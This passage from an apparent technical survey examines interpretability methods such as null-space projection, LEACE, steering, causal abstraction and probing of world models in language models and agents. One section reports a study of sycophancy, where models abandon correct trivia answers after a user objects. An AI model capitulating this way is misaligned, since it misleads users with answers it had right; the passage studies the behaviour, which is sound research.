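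Null-space projection relies on the probe's direction, and a trained probe tends to put weight on correlated features. Kumar and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 of *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the first projection already damages the features the model uses for its task, under the same assumptions as their lemma about max-margin probes. If the probe gives any weight to the target's own coordinates, the projection mixes them with the task's coordinates, and no later projection can undo the mixing. If it gives them no weight, the projection leaves the target intact. Each further projection in a new direction shrinks the activations, and enough projections reduce them to zero.

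The four training points from the discussion of the lemma show how this happens. The first coordinate measured the target, the second measured the confound, and the max-margin probe for the target weighted both equally. Suppose the model's output is the sign of the second coordinate, so the model doesn't use the target. Projecting out the probe's direction turns $(h_1,h_2)$ into $\big(\tfrac{h_1-h_2}{2},\tfrac{h_2-h_1}{2}\big)$.

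| Activations | Output | Activations after one projection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | (0, 0) | undecided |
| (4, −1) | − | (2.5, −2.5) | − |
| (−1, −1) | − | (0, 0) | undecided |
| (−4, 1) | + | (−2.5, 2.5) | + |

The model's output is now at chance on half of the points, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and we would conclude from amnesic probing that the model uses the target. The edit has also created a dependence on the target, because the second coordinate now contains $h_1$. For example, a new point at (3, 1) would move to (1, −1) and get the opposite output. A new probe can still do better than chance on the remaining line, so the procedure would run a second round and reduce every point to (0, 0).

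Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They trained text classifiers only on examples that shared one value of a concept, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then removed the concept with null-space projection. For a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences, the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for the removal. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

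Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. This was tested on an artificial dataset where the concept could be changed in the text itself. When the concept and task agreed on 80% of examples, changing the concept after seven rounds of removal moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before any removal.

The random-direction control can't catch this error, because removing a slanted probe's direction damages features the task needs, while removing random directions mostly leaves them intact. Restoring the target's true label is a better check, but it weakens as the correlation grows. If the target and the feature the model uses agree on 95% of examples, a retrained output layer can recover 95% accuracy from the target's label alone, and the test will seem to confirm that only the target was removed.

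### What LEACE guarantees

Concept erasure has improved since then. *LEACE* (2023) starts from the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activations. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every example sat at its class average. If those averages are equal, all the examples would then sit at the same point, so a constant guess does just as well.

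Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the affine one that moves the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no target it amounts to

$$h'=h-a\,\hat s(h),$$

where $\hat s$ is the score of a least-squares probe, shifted to average zero, and $a$ is the probe's pattern in the sense of Haufe and colleagues. LEACE thus uses the readout direction to estimate how much of the target an input carries, and subtracts that amount along the encoding direction. In the four-point example, the class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so LEACE never touches the second and the model's output stays the same. If the activations are centred and have equal, uncorrelated variance in all directions, the two directions coincide. LEACE then simply projects out the difference of means, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

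LEACE also removed only 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, whereas 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and a probe still did better than chance. The results differ on where BERT uses parts of speech, since null-space projection did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers, so if the LEACE result is right, parts of speech are easiest to read well before the layer where they matter most.

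*LEACE* also erased parts of speech from each layer of larger language models in turn. The prediction error of LLaMA 30B rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The error of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have an error of 2.66, even though it also has no access to the part of speech in context. So at least some of the damage to Pythia must come from something other than the loss of part-of-speech information.

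LEACE is limited as a tool for testing use because its guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit it and covers only linear readouts. For example, if a target is the exclusive-or of two activations, the average activations are already equal across its classes, so LEACE changes nothing and the next layer can still compute the target.

Correlation is a more serious obstacle. Let $h_1=y$ be the target and $h_2=c+e$ a confound with noise $e$ of standard deviation 0.5, where $y$ and $c$ are $\pm1$ and agree on 95% of inputs. The model outputs the sign of $h_2$ to report $c$, and is right 98% of the time. LEACE has to equalise the averages for $y$, and the second coordinate differs between the two classes as well, so it becomes

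$$h_2'=c+e-0.9\,y .$$

Where $y$ and $c$ agree, only a tenth of the model's signal is left, and its accuracy falls to 60%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses $y$.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. If a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are associated, any edit that makes the attribute linearly unreadable overall must either delete the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable within at least one task class. In the example, among inputs with $c=1$, $h_2'$ averages 0.1 if $y=1$ and 1.9 if $y=-1$.

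He and colleagues were concerned with privacy, for instance whether chest X-ray data shared to diagnose a collapsed lung also reveal that the patient had a chest tube. Their solution is to equalise the averages separately within each task class. In the example, this edit would leave $h_2$ unchanged. It would also be a better test of whether the model uses what the probe reads, but a researcher has to know and label the confound to apply it.

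### Steering and silencing

Instead of deleting a property, a researcher can add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, $h'=h+\alpha v$, and check whether the behaviour becomes more common as $\alpha$ grows. Any large change to the activations can disturb a model, so the standard control repeats the test with random directions of the same length. When Sahoo and colleagues steered a model between reasoning modes, a quarter of the random directions did at least as well as the direction they were testing.

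Beating random directions is not strong evidence that the model uses the target property. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so a confound that the model uses would beat them as easily as the target would. Directions for other properties, fitted to the same data, make a stricter comparison.

For very small pushes, the effect on the model's loss is given by the slope of the loss along $v$, which one can compute without any edit. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much of this slope lies along a probe's directions at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. They compared it with random directions and subtracted the result for a control task with random labels. For several properties, the measure peaked and then declined while the probe's performance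 stayed level. A property can therefore remain easy to decode while mattering less to next-word prediction, although a small slope shows only that small changes have little effect.

Steering shows at most that a direction *can* change the behaviour. To test whether the model normally relies on it, researchers remove the component along $v$, which some call silencing, and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Even in a simple case, detecting, steering and silencing can require two different directions. One such case is the earlier example, in which $h_1=y+n$ and $h_2=n$, with noise $n$, when the model reads only $h_1$.

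| | Direction (1, −1) | Direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting $y$ | perfect | 69% accurate |
| Steering: change in $h_1$ for a push of length 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Silencing: what remains in $h_1$ | $y/2+n$ | nothing |

The perfect detector steers reasonably well, so it would pass the usual checks, yet removing it only halves the target's effect.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied silencing for one kind of sycophancy, in which a model answers a trivia question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user objects. They call this switch a flip. To find a direction, they took questions that produced both outcomes under different kinds of objection and averaged the difference in activations between flips and cases where the model kept its answer. Before collecting any data, they decided to use a direction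 only if its AUROC on held-out questions reached 0.70. No direction qualified in the models below 7 billion parameters, but one did in each of the three larger models.

They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models and asked new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before removal | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
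| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest score had a clear effect. The direction in the smallest model had no measurable effect, although it separated flips from non-flips significantly better than with shuffled labels. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model.

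The data only weakly support such a rule. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B remains possible. The two results differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about the same size. The Llama result excludes an effect of −4.8, but 13% of that model's answers fell into repetition loops, both with and without the edit. Each score also comes from a different model, so some other difference between the models may explain the results.

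Aamir and Bin Adil's control also has a gap. They argue that the edit isn't generally disruptive because removing the rejected direction had no effect, but they ran that test in another model and didn't remove random directions from Qwen2.5-7B. The direction may also partly encode the wording of the objection, because whenever two answers to the same question had opposite outcomes, they followed different kinds of objection. But when Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction within each kind of objection, the directions all pointed broadly the same way, so wording is unlikely to be the full explanation.

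### Swapping in the value from another input

Worse performance alone is weak evidence of what the model was doing with the information. Harding's test of use therefore requires the output to change in the expected way. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, credits Ravfogel and colleagues with a similar requirement from 2021. With interchange interventions, researchers go further and predict the output for each individual edit.

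The prediction comes from a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network follows. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The inputs $a,b,c,d$ are each 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether "$a$ equals $b$" and "$c$ equals $d$" have the same truth value. The proposed algorithm computes $B_1=[a=b]$ and $B_2=[c=d]$, then answers yes if $B_1=B_2$. The network's first layer computes

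$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,c-d),\quad h_4=\max(0,d-c),$$

and with $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_3+h_4$, the later layers output

$$Y=\max\big(0,\;|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big),$$

where zero means yes.

An *alignment* gives each variable of the algorithm its own part of the activations, without overlap, and a map that translates the values of that part into values of the variable. Here $B_1$ gets the pair $(h_1,h_2)$, which translates to "true" if the two numbers are equal, and $B_2$ gets $(h_3,h_4)$ in the same way. To test the alignment of $B_1$:

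1. Run the network on a base input, such as (0, 0, 1, 0). Here $a=b$ but $c\neq d$, so $p=0$, $q=1$ and $Y=0.01$, which means no.
2. Run it on a source input with a different value of $B_1$, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and save $(h_1,h_2)=(1,0)$.
3. Run the base input again with the saved pair in place of its own. Now $p=q=1$ and $Y=0$, which means yes.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With $B_1$ set to false and $B_2$ already false, the two are equal, so it also answers yes.

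Suppose someone had aligned $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone. A probe on $h_1$ predicts $B_1$ with 75% accuracy if all inputs are equally likely. But for the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), $h_1$ is zero, so the swap changes nothing. The network still outputs no while the algorithm outputs yes, which shows that the alignment is wrong.

The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the two agree under every intervention of this kind. Write $i$ for an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ for its counterpart in the algorithm and $\tau$ for the translation from network states to algorithm states. The condition is then

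$$\tau\big(\text{network run under } i\big)=\text{algorithm run under }\omega(i).$$

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't by itself locate the variables in the network, which is why the definition also needs an alignment. Researchers can't try every intervention on a large model, so they report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tested pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

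Unlike a large steering push, a swap inserts values that the network produces on actual inputs, though they may never normally occur together with the base input's other activations. If every source input that differs from the base in the target also differs in a confound, the swap transfers both, and the behaviour changes as predicted whichever one the model uses. The researcher therefore still needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one of the two.

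### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

In real networks, a variable rarely has its own neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activations with an invertible alignment map $\varphi$, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and then apply $\varphi^{-1}$. They train $\varphi$ so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. $\varphi$ is usually a rotation, which can find a variable spread over many neurons if it is encoded linearly, but the definition does not require a rotation.

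Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations produce each possible output;
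- the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the second condition holds for most transformers. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a powerful enough $\varphi$ can compute any intermediate value of the algorithm and store it in separate coordinates. After the swap, $\varphi^{-1}$ can produce activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the resulting activations into the output.

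Their experiments go beyond the theorem by also covering networks that can't do the task. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task even with full training. In a small network for an equality task like the one above, rotations worked worse at the third layer than at the first, which seemed to show where the network stores the variables. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

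Rotations were much better at distinguishing between networks. For the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear representations but that they can't justify the inference. Rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

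The same choice arose for probes, where usable information depends on the family of predictors. Geiger and colleagues recall an older version of the problem in philosophy, the "triviality arguments", which convinced many that a system doesn't run a program merely because its physical states can be mapped to computational states. They accept that looser maps admit too many claims about representation, and argue that the question of which maps to allow should be considered alongside generalisation and prediction.

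Sutter and colleagues' results give this answer some support. They prove only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input therefore exposes at least some empty alignments, but not all of them, since the perfect scores on random networks also came from held-out sentences, though ones with familiar names.

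Researchers can also restrict the map directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so the map can't amplify a faint trace of the input into a full-sized variable. Another option is to borrow controls from probing. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied Hewitt and Liang's random-label control to causal abstraction in 2024, and a comparison with random weights would have exposed the nonlinear maps immediately. These methods don't settle which restriction is right for a given network, and a linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

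### When an edit changes nothing

A successful edit can mislead about what the model uses, but an edit with no effect is often harder to interpret. The simplest reason is that the model may have a second copy of the information. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal the target $y=\pm1$ and the output is the sign of $h_1+h_2$. Setting either one to zero changes no output, even though the output depends only on the target. LEACE would remove both copies because it removes all linear traces of the target from the activations it edits. It would miss a copy at another token, which a later layer could use to restore what the edit removed.

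The edit may also come too late, as Elazar and colleagues suspect for phrase boundaries, or it may miss a nonlinear encoding. The test may also not require the target. For example, a model that represents a mug's height need not use it to answer a question about the mug's colour.

Small experiments add to the uncertainty, as the wide interval for the smallest model in the capitulation study shows. A null result is more convincing if the same procedure changes the model's behaviour when applied to a property the model is known to use. Aamir and Bin Adil ran a similar check for detection, and their method perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one in all eight models. They ran no such check for removal, so it is hard to tell whether the Llama model does not use the direction or the edit failed to remove it.

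## Relating activations to abstractions of an environment

Every test so far starts from a target a researcher chose. This is fairly safe for parts of speech, because linguists broadly agree on what a noun is, but an environment has no such standard description. A network that navigates a maze might track its position, its distance from the exit, its next turn or something no researcher has thought of, and these quantities tend to vary together.

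### Rival summaries of one maze

Take an open grid of 7 × 7 cells with the goal in the bottom-left corner. Let $x$ and $y$ be the agent's column and row, counted from the goal, so the distance to the goal is $d=x+y$. Suppose the activations contain $d$ and nothing else about where the agent is. A researcher who expects to find a map trains a linear probe for $x$. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the best the probe can do is predict $d/2$, which gives

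$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,d)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)\operatorname{Var}(d)}=\frac12 .$$

If column and row have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, this becomes $(1+\rho)/2$. For an agent that usually travels near the diagonal, $\rho$ might be 0.9, so the probe would score 0.95. The researcher would conclude that the network has a map, although its activations are the same at (1, 3) and (3, 1).

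It is even easier to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network tracks distance when it tracks only its position. A linear probe for distance still scores a perfect 1 in that case, because the distance $x+y$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Controls that use random labels or untrained networks help little here, because both quantities are real features that a trained network may well compute. Conditional probing helps if the researcher thinks of the rival quantity. With distance as the baseline, the activations in the first example add nothing about the column. Moving the goal also helps. If the goal can be in any cell, every layout is as likely as its mirror image, so the average column is the middle one at every distance, and a probe given only the distance gets an $R^2$ of zero.

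The network's variable can be coarser or finer than the researcher's. For example, the network might represent only distance when the researcher is probing for position. The network can also use different categories, as Othello-GPT does when it represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

### Which details a task needs

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether language models track the state of the world. A model may keep only what its task requires, so the result depends on whether the probe's target is part of that. They borrowed three levels of abstraction from reinforcement learning, each with its own rule for when two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may count as the same:

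- A *world-irrelevant* abstraction merges them only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. Despite its name, it keeps everything needed to simulate the environment.
- A *Q\*-irrelevant* abstraction merges them if $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$. Here $Q^*$ is the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.
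- A *π\*-irrelevant* abstraction merges them if the optimal action is the same.

The table shows these rules applied to the 7 × 7 grid, assuming that every move counts equally and that an agent stays where it is if it walks into an outer wall.

| What the abstraction preserves | Number of abstract states | What the agent must track |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 49 | Its exact cell |
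| The value of every action | 33 | Its distance, and which outer walls it touches |
| The best actions | 4 | Whether it has reached the goal's column, row, both or neither |

Distance by itself matches none of the three levels. It says how far the agent has to go, but not which way.

To test language models, Li and colleagues wrote a planning task called RePlace. The prompt describes containers and their contents, a desired arrangement and the actions taken so far, and the model has to supply the remaining actions. In one example, the agent has just moved to a basket that contains a creature and a letter, and it should end up holding the letter and a key from the next container. A full description lists where every object is and should be. To choose the next action, the agent needs only to know that the letter comes next and is within reach. A middle level of description adds to these facts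 where the agent is, what it holds and which containers it still has to visit.

They trained small nonlinear probes for each of these facts and rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0% and perfect prediction gets 100%. The models included Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached the desired arrangement 3% of the time with worked examples in the prompt and 88% of the time after fine-tuning.

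Models that could do the task, through fine-tuning or better pretraining, mostly kept the two goal-oriented levels and discarded much of the wider world state. Models that performed near chance represented none of the levels well. The study also offers a different interpretation of Othello-GPT. The legal moves reveal most of the board, so a network that learned only what it needs to predict legal moves would still encode nearly the whole board.

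However, probes are almost guaranteed to succeed at the coarsest level. Li and colleagues probed the activations from which the model predicts its next action, and if the model is about to write "grab the letter", those activations must encode the letter. Evidence for the middle level is more informative, because that level includes containers the agent will visit later. The missing world state is harder to interpret. The prompt describes the starting arrangement and the model can attend to those tokens, so the last token's activations don't need to encode it too.

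### Changing the rules of the world

A nonlinear probe may also compute the state of the world on its own, from the starting position and the list of moves. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) gives a way to measure this when the researcher knows how the training text was generated.

In one experiment, a language model with 350 million parameters was trained on a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training text gives the grid before and after the program, followed by the program, which has 6 to 10 actions such as "move" and "turn right". The text doesn't show the grid between actions. The probes had to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

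As a control, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the actions so that, for example, "turn right" made the robot turn left. They then trained a new probe to predict, from the same activations, where the robot would have been under the altered rules. If the activations contain only the starting grid and the program, both sets of rules should be equally hard for a probe to learn. If the probe for the real rules does better, that advantage must come from the language model.

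Let $\text{acc}(A,B)$ be the probe's accuracy if the language model learned from text generated by rules $A$ and the probe predicts states under rules $B$. With $M$ for the real rules and $M'$ for the altered ones, the effect of the language model's training is

$$\text{acc}(M,M)-\text{acc}(M',M).$$

Computing the second term would require training another language model, so Jin and Rinard subtract $\text{acc}(M,M')$ instead, which requires only another probe. This substitution can't exaggerate the effect as long as $\text{acc}(M,M')$ is at least as large as $\text{acc}(M',M)$. The two should be equal here, because the rules differ only in which word stands for which action.

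The table gives approximate results in percent for probes with one and two hidden layers. Programs in the training text ended after 6 to 10 actions, so the language model had seen examples of the grid only after that many actions.

| Actions executed | One layer: real rules | One layer: advantage over altered rules | Two layers: real rules | Two layers: advantage over altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
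| 6 to 10 | 48 | 12 | 51 | 15 |
| 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 | 52 | 4 | 58 | 7 |

Probes had higher raw accuracy on the steps the model never saw, so the model seemed to encode more about those steps than about the ones it saw. The control reversed this comparison, because probes reached most of their accuracy on the unseen steps under the wrong rules too. Every probe, including a linear one, was still more accurate under the correct rules, so the model had learned something about the intermediate states.

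This control is fairer than random labels, since the altered world is as orderly as the real one. But it requires a counterfactual world that makes sense, and Jin and Rinard acknowledge that one may not exist for parts of speech, since it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The control also can't show which summary of the environment the network tracks. A position probe would do better under the real rules even if the network tracked only the robot's distance from some landmark, because that distance also depends on what the actions really do.

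### A lockout that the transcript never mentions

A 2026 experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, tracks a state that can be inferred from its input text but is never written there. The model read about 4,000 simulated login sessions. Three failed attempts lock the account and logging out resets the count, but the third failure produces the same error message as the first two. A session is always in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked".

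A linear probe identified the state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words of the transcript. When the same events could lead to different states depending on their order, the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4%. The model's activations therefore reflect the order of events as well as their number. The experimenters used layer 18, although layer 4 gave higher accuracy, because probes on the early layers could also learn random labels tied to the transcript's phrasing.

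The probe could not distinguish "two failures" from "locked". It was right in 50.8% of the order-dependent cases, and stating the rules in the prompt raised this only to 56%. Just after the second failure, the probe classified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time. After five to eight uneventful turns, its accuracy on "two failures" fell to 10%, while its accuracy on "locked" rose to 96%.

The experimenters describe this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked, but the probe's training data may explain it just as well. A locked account stays locked, while the "two failures" state ends with the next login attempt or a logout, so a long quiet stretch is probably more common after a lockout. A probe that can detect the quiet stretch but not the number of failures would learn to predict "locked".

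To find out whether such errors come from the model or the probe, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should give the same wrong answer. The new probes agreed on only 34% of the cases the original probe got wrong, which suggests that the errors came from the probes. This check is easy and useful, but agreement would not have proved that the model was mistaken, because two probes can share a confound. The probes' failure also does not show that the model stores no count. The experiment used only linear probes, and a count might exist in a nonlinear form or at the tokens of the failed attempts.

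### The grid agent's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for a complete map of the grid, which the prompt shows in full. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly as agent, goal, wall, open or padding, while a linear probe got 39.1% right. The paper takes this gap as a sign that the model encodes its environment nonlinearly.

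The design of the probe undermines that inference. For each cell, the researchers appended the cell's coordinates $(x,y)$ to the activations $h$ and asked what the cell contains. A linear probe's score for the answer "agent" is then

$$w^\top h+u\,x+v\,y+b .$$

This score differs between two cells of the same grid by $u\,(x_1-x_2)+v\,(y_1-y_2)$, which doesn't involve $h$. The probe therefore ranks the cells in the same order for every grid. It could not locate the agent even if two of the activations were the agent's coordinates. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict those coordinates directly, or train a separate linear probe for each cell. The study did probe directly for the distance to the goal, and the linear probe did no worse than the nonlinear one. The linear probe's $R^2$ was 0.42 before the model's written reasoning and 0.47 after it, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for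 the nonlinear probe.

The change during reasoning fits what Li, Cao and Cheung found. Accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a small decoder's accuracy in predicting the next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. As the model settles on a move, its activations seem to contain less information about the map and more about the decision.

The researchers also treated the decoded map as the agent's beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded one, which they take as evidence that many failures come from a faulty map. But on an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would be optimal on a wrong map by chance. Conversely, of the moves that were mistakes on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were optimal on the real grid, depending on its size. Overall, the agent's moves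 fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, so the probe probably introduced at least some of the map's errors.

Editing the activations gave inconclusive results. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at a single layer changed none of 456 actions, while replacing them at all layers always changed the action. The model may have several copies of the grid, or the important steps may happen at layers the researchers didn't test.

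### When theory predicts the shape

In all these cases, the researcher proposes a variable and tests whether a probe can find it. For some artificial data, researchers can derive mathematically, before any probing, what an ideal predictor should track, including its geometry.

Suppose that a hidden switch is either in position A or B. At each step it emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in position A and 0.2 in position B, and then it stays put with probability 0.9. An observer sees only the emitted symbols. The best predictions come from a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, updated after every symbol. Starting from 50%, the belief in A rises to 74% after one 1 and to about 84% after two. In general, if $T^{(z)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting symbol $z$ while moving from hidden state $i$ to $j$, the belief $b$ (a row of probabilities) becomes

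$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf 1$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one.

The switch has two positions, but the observer's belief about it can take a huge number of values. A probe for the position would have the wrong target, even with perfect labels, because the observer can't know the position. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur sometimes form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

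In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and looked for a linear map from the activations to the predicted beliefs. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged during training, and networks with a clearer version of it predicted the data better. The resemblance is much stronger evidence than a good score on a yes-or-no label, because a confound would have to reproduce an intricate shape.

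Real networks don't represent the ideal belief states exactly. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate representations form fractals that are related to the ideal belief states but distinct from them. They attribute the difference to architectural limits on how a transformer can update beliefs. A probe for the ideal beliefs would therefore partly succeed on these representations, much as the position probe partly succeeds on distance.

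The larger obstacle is that the theory requires a known process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches language models for triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives, but notes that the hidden variables of ordinary text have no ground-truth labels to check the beliefs against. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) compromises by adding a hidden variable with eight states to text that otherwise looks natural, then training a small transformer on it. It also distinguishes the shape formed by the model's beliefs about the variable from the arrangement of the eight states themselves, which is easily confused with it.

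### Positions on a curve

A network may track the exact variable a researcher has in mind but not store it along a straight line. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different positions of the car formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Moving the activations along the curve made the car roll smoothly up and down the hill, but moving them in a straight line between two positions produced garbled frames or made the car jump to an unrelated place.

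A linear probe can miss such a bend completely. Let a position $\theta$ run from 0 to $\pi$, and let the network store it as a point on a half circle, $h=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. If all positions are equally likely, the best linear probe uses only the first coordinate, and its score is

$$R^2=\frac{96}{\pi^4}\approx0.986 .$$

A straight edit from one end of the half circle to the other passes through the circle's centre, (0, 0), which corresponds to no position, even though almost anyone would call this representation linear.

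In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the score and the positions of objects. Nonlinear probes did only marginally better, so Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear. The small gain is weak evidence for this, because a perfect nonlinear probe would also gain just 0.014 on the half circle. Zhang also shifted the activations along the probes' directions, which changed the networks' predictions in a correlated way, and this is better evidence. It makes sense that these networks keep so much of the game's state, because they have to predict the next frame, not just pick a good move.

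In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues measured curvature in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities, then compared the distances between answers in the activations with the distances in the outputs. The table gives the correlation between the two, with activation distance measured either along the curve or in a straight line.

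| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Moving the activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday took the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line between the same two points, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

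These results come from layer 28 of 32, so the close match with the outputs may partly reflect how little computation remains. The curve also doesn't solve the problem of choosing a variable, because Wurgaft and colleagues already knew that the concept was the day of the week and grouped the activations by the correct day before drawing the curve.

### Letting the network choose

*Asking without Telling* (2020) is an early attempt to discover a network's own categories. Its method, latent subclass learning, trains a classifier that can answer a yes-or-no question only by assigning each input to one of several unnamed subclasses, which the researcher then inspects. With activations from BERT and ELMo, the classifier separated the names of people from other names, and large numbers from small ones, although the training labels marked neither distinction.

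The subclasses may depend on the probe as well as the network, and the study leaves the effect of the probe's architecture to future work. A researcher still has to choose the yes-or-no question. For a maze, asking about the agent's position could reveal different categories than asking about its next move.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a more ambitious programme. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that distant parts of the world influence each other only through small summaries, that many kinds of learning system converge on subsets of these summaries, and that the summaries match concepts people recognise. For example, anyone can estimate a turning gear's speed from any patch of its surface, but the jiggling of one atom leaves no trace elsewhere. Different minds should therefore learn about the speed and ignore the atom's motion.

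If this is right, it should be possible to build an instrument that finds the summaries, which Wentworth's *The Pragmascope Idea* calls a *pragmascope*. Wentworth compares it to a thermometer, which is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. A pragmascope would take in a trained network, and perhaps its environment, and return the summaries the network uses. Two networks trained on the same data should then give overlapping results, and a network should predict well only where the instrument finds the relevant concepts. Wentworth had some guesses from the mathematics about the format of the output, but no settled answer.

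### What makes a summary natural

Wentworth and David Lorell have since given the idea a precise form in *Natural Latents* (2025). In the simplest case, two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have a summary $\Lambda$, which must meet two conditions:

$$\text{mediation: } I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=0,\qquad \text{redundancy: } I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)=I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=0 .$$

Mediation requires that $\Lambda$ account for everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy requires that either part alone provide as much information about $\Lambda$ as both together.

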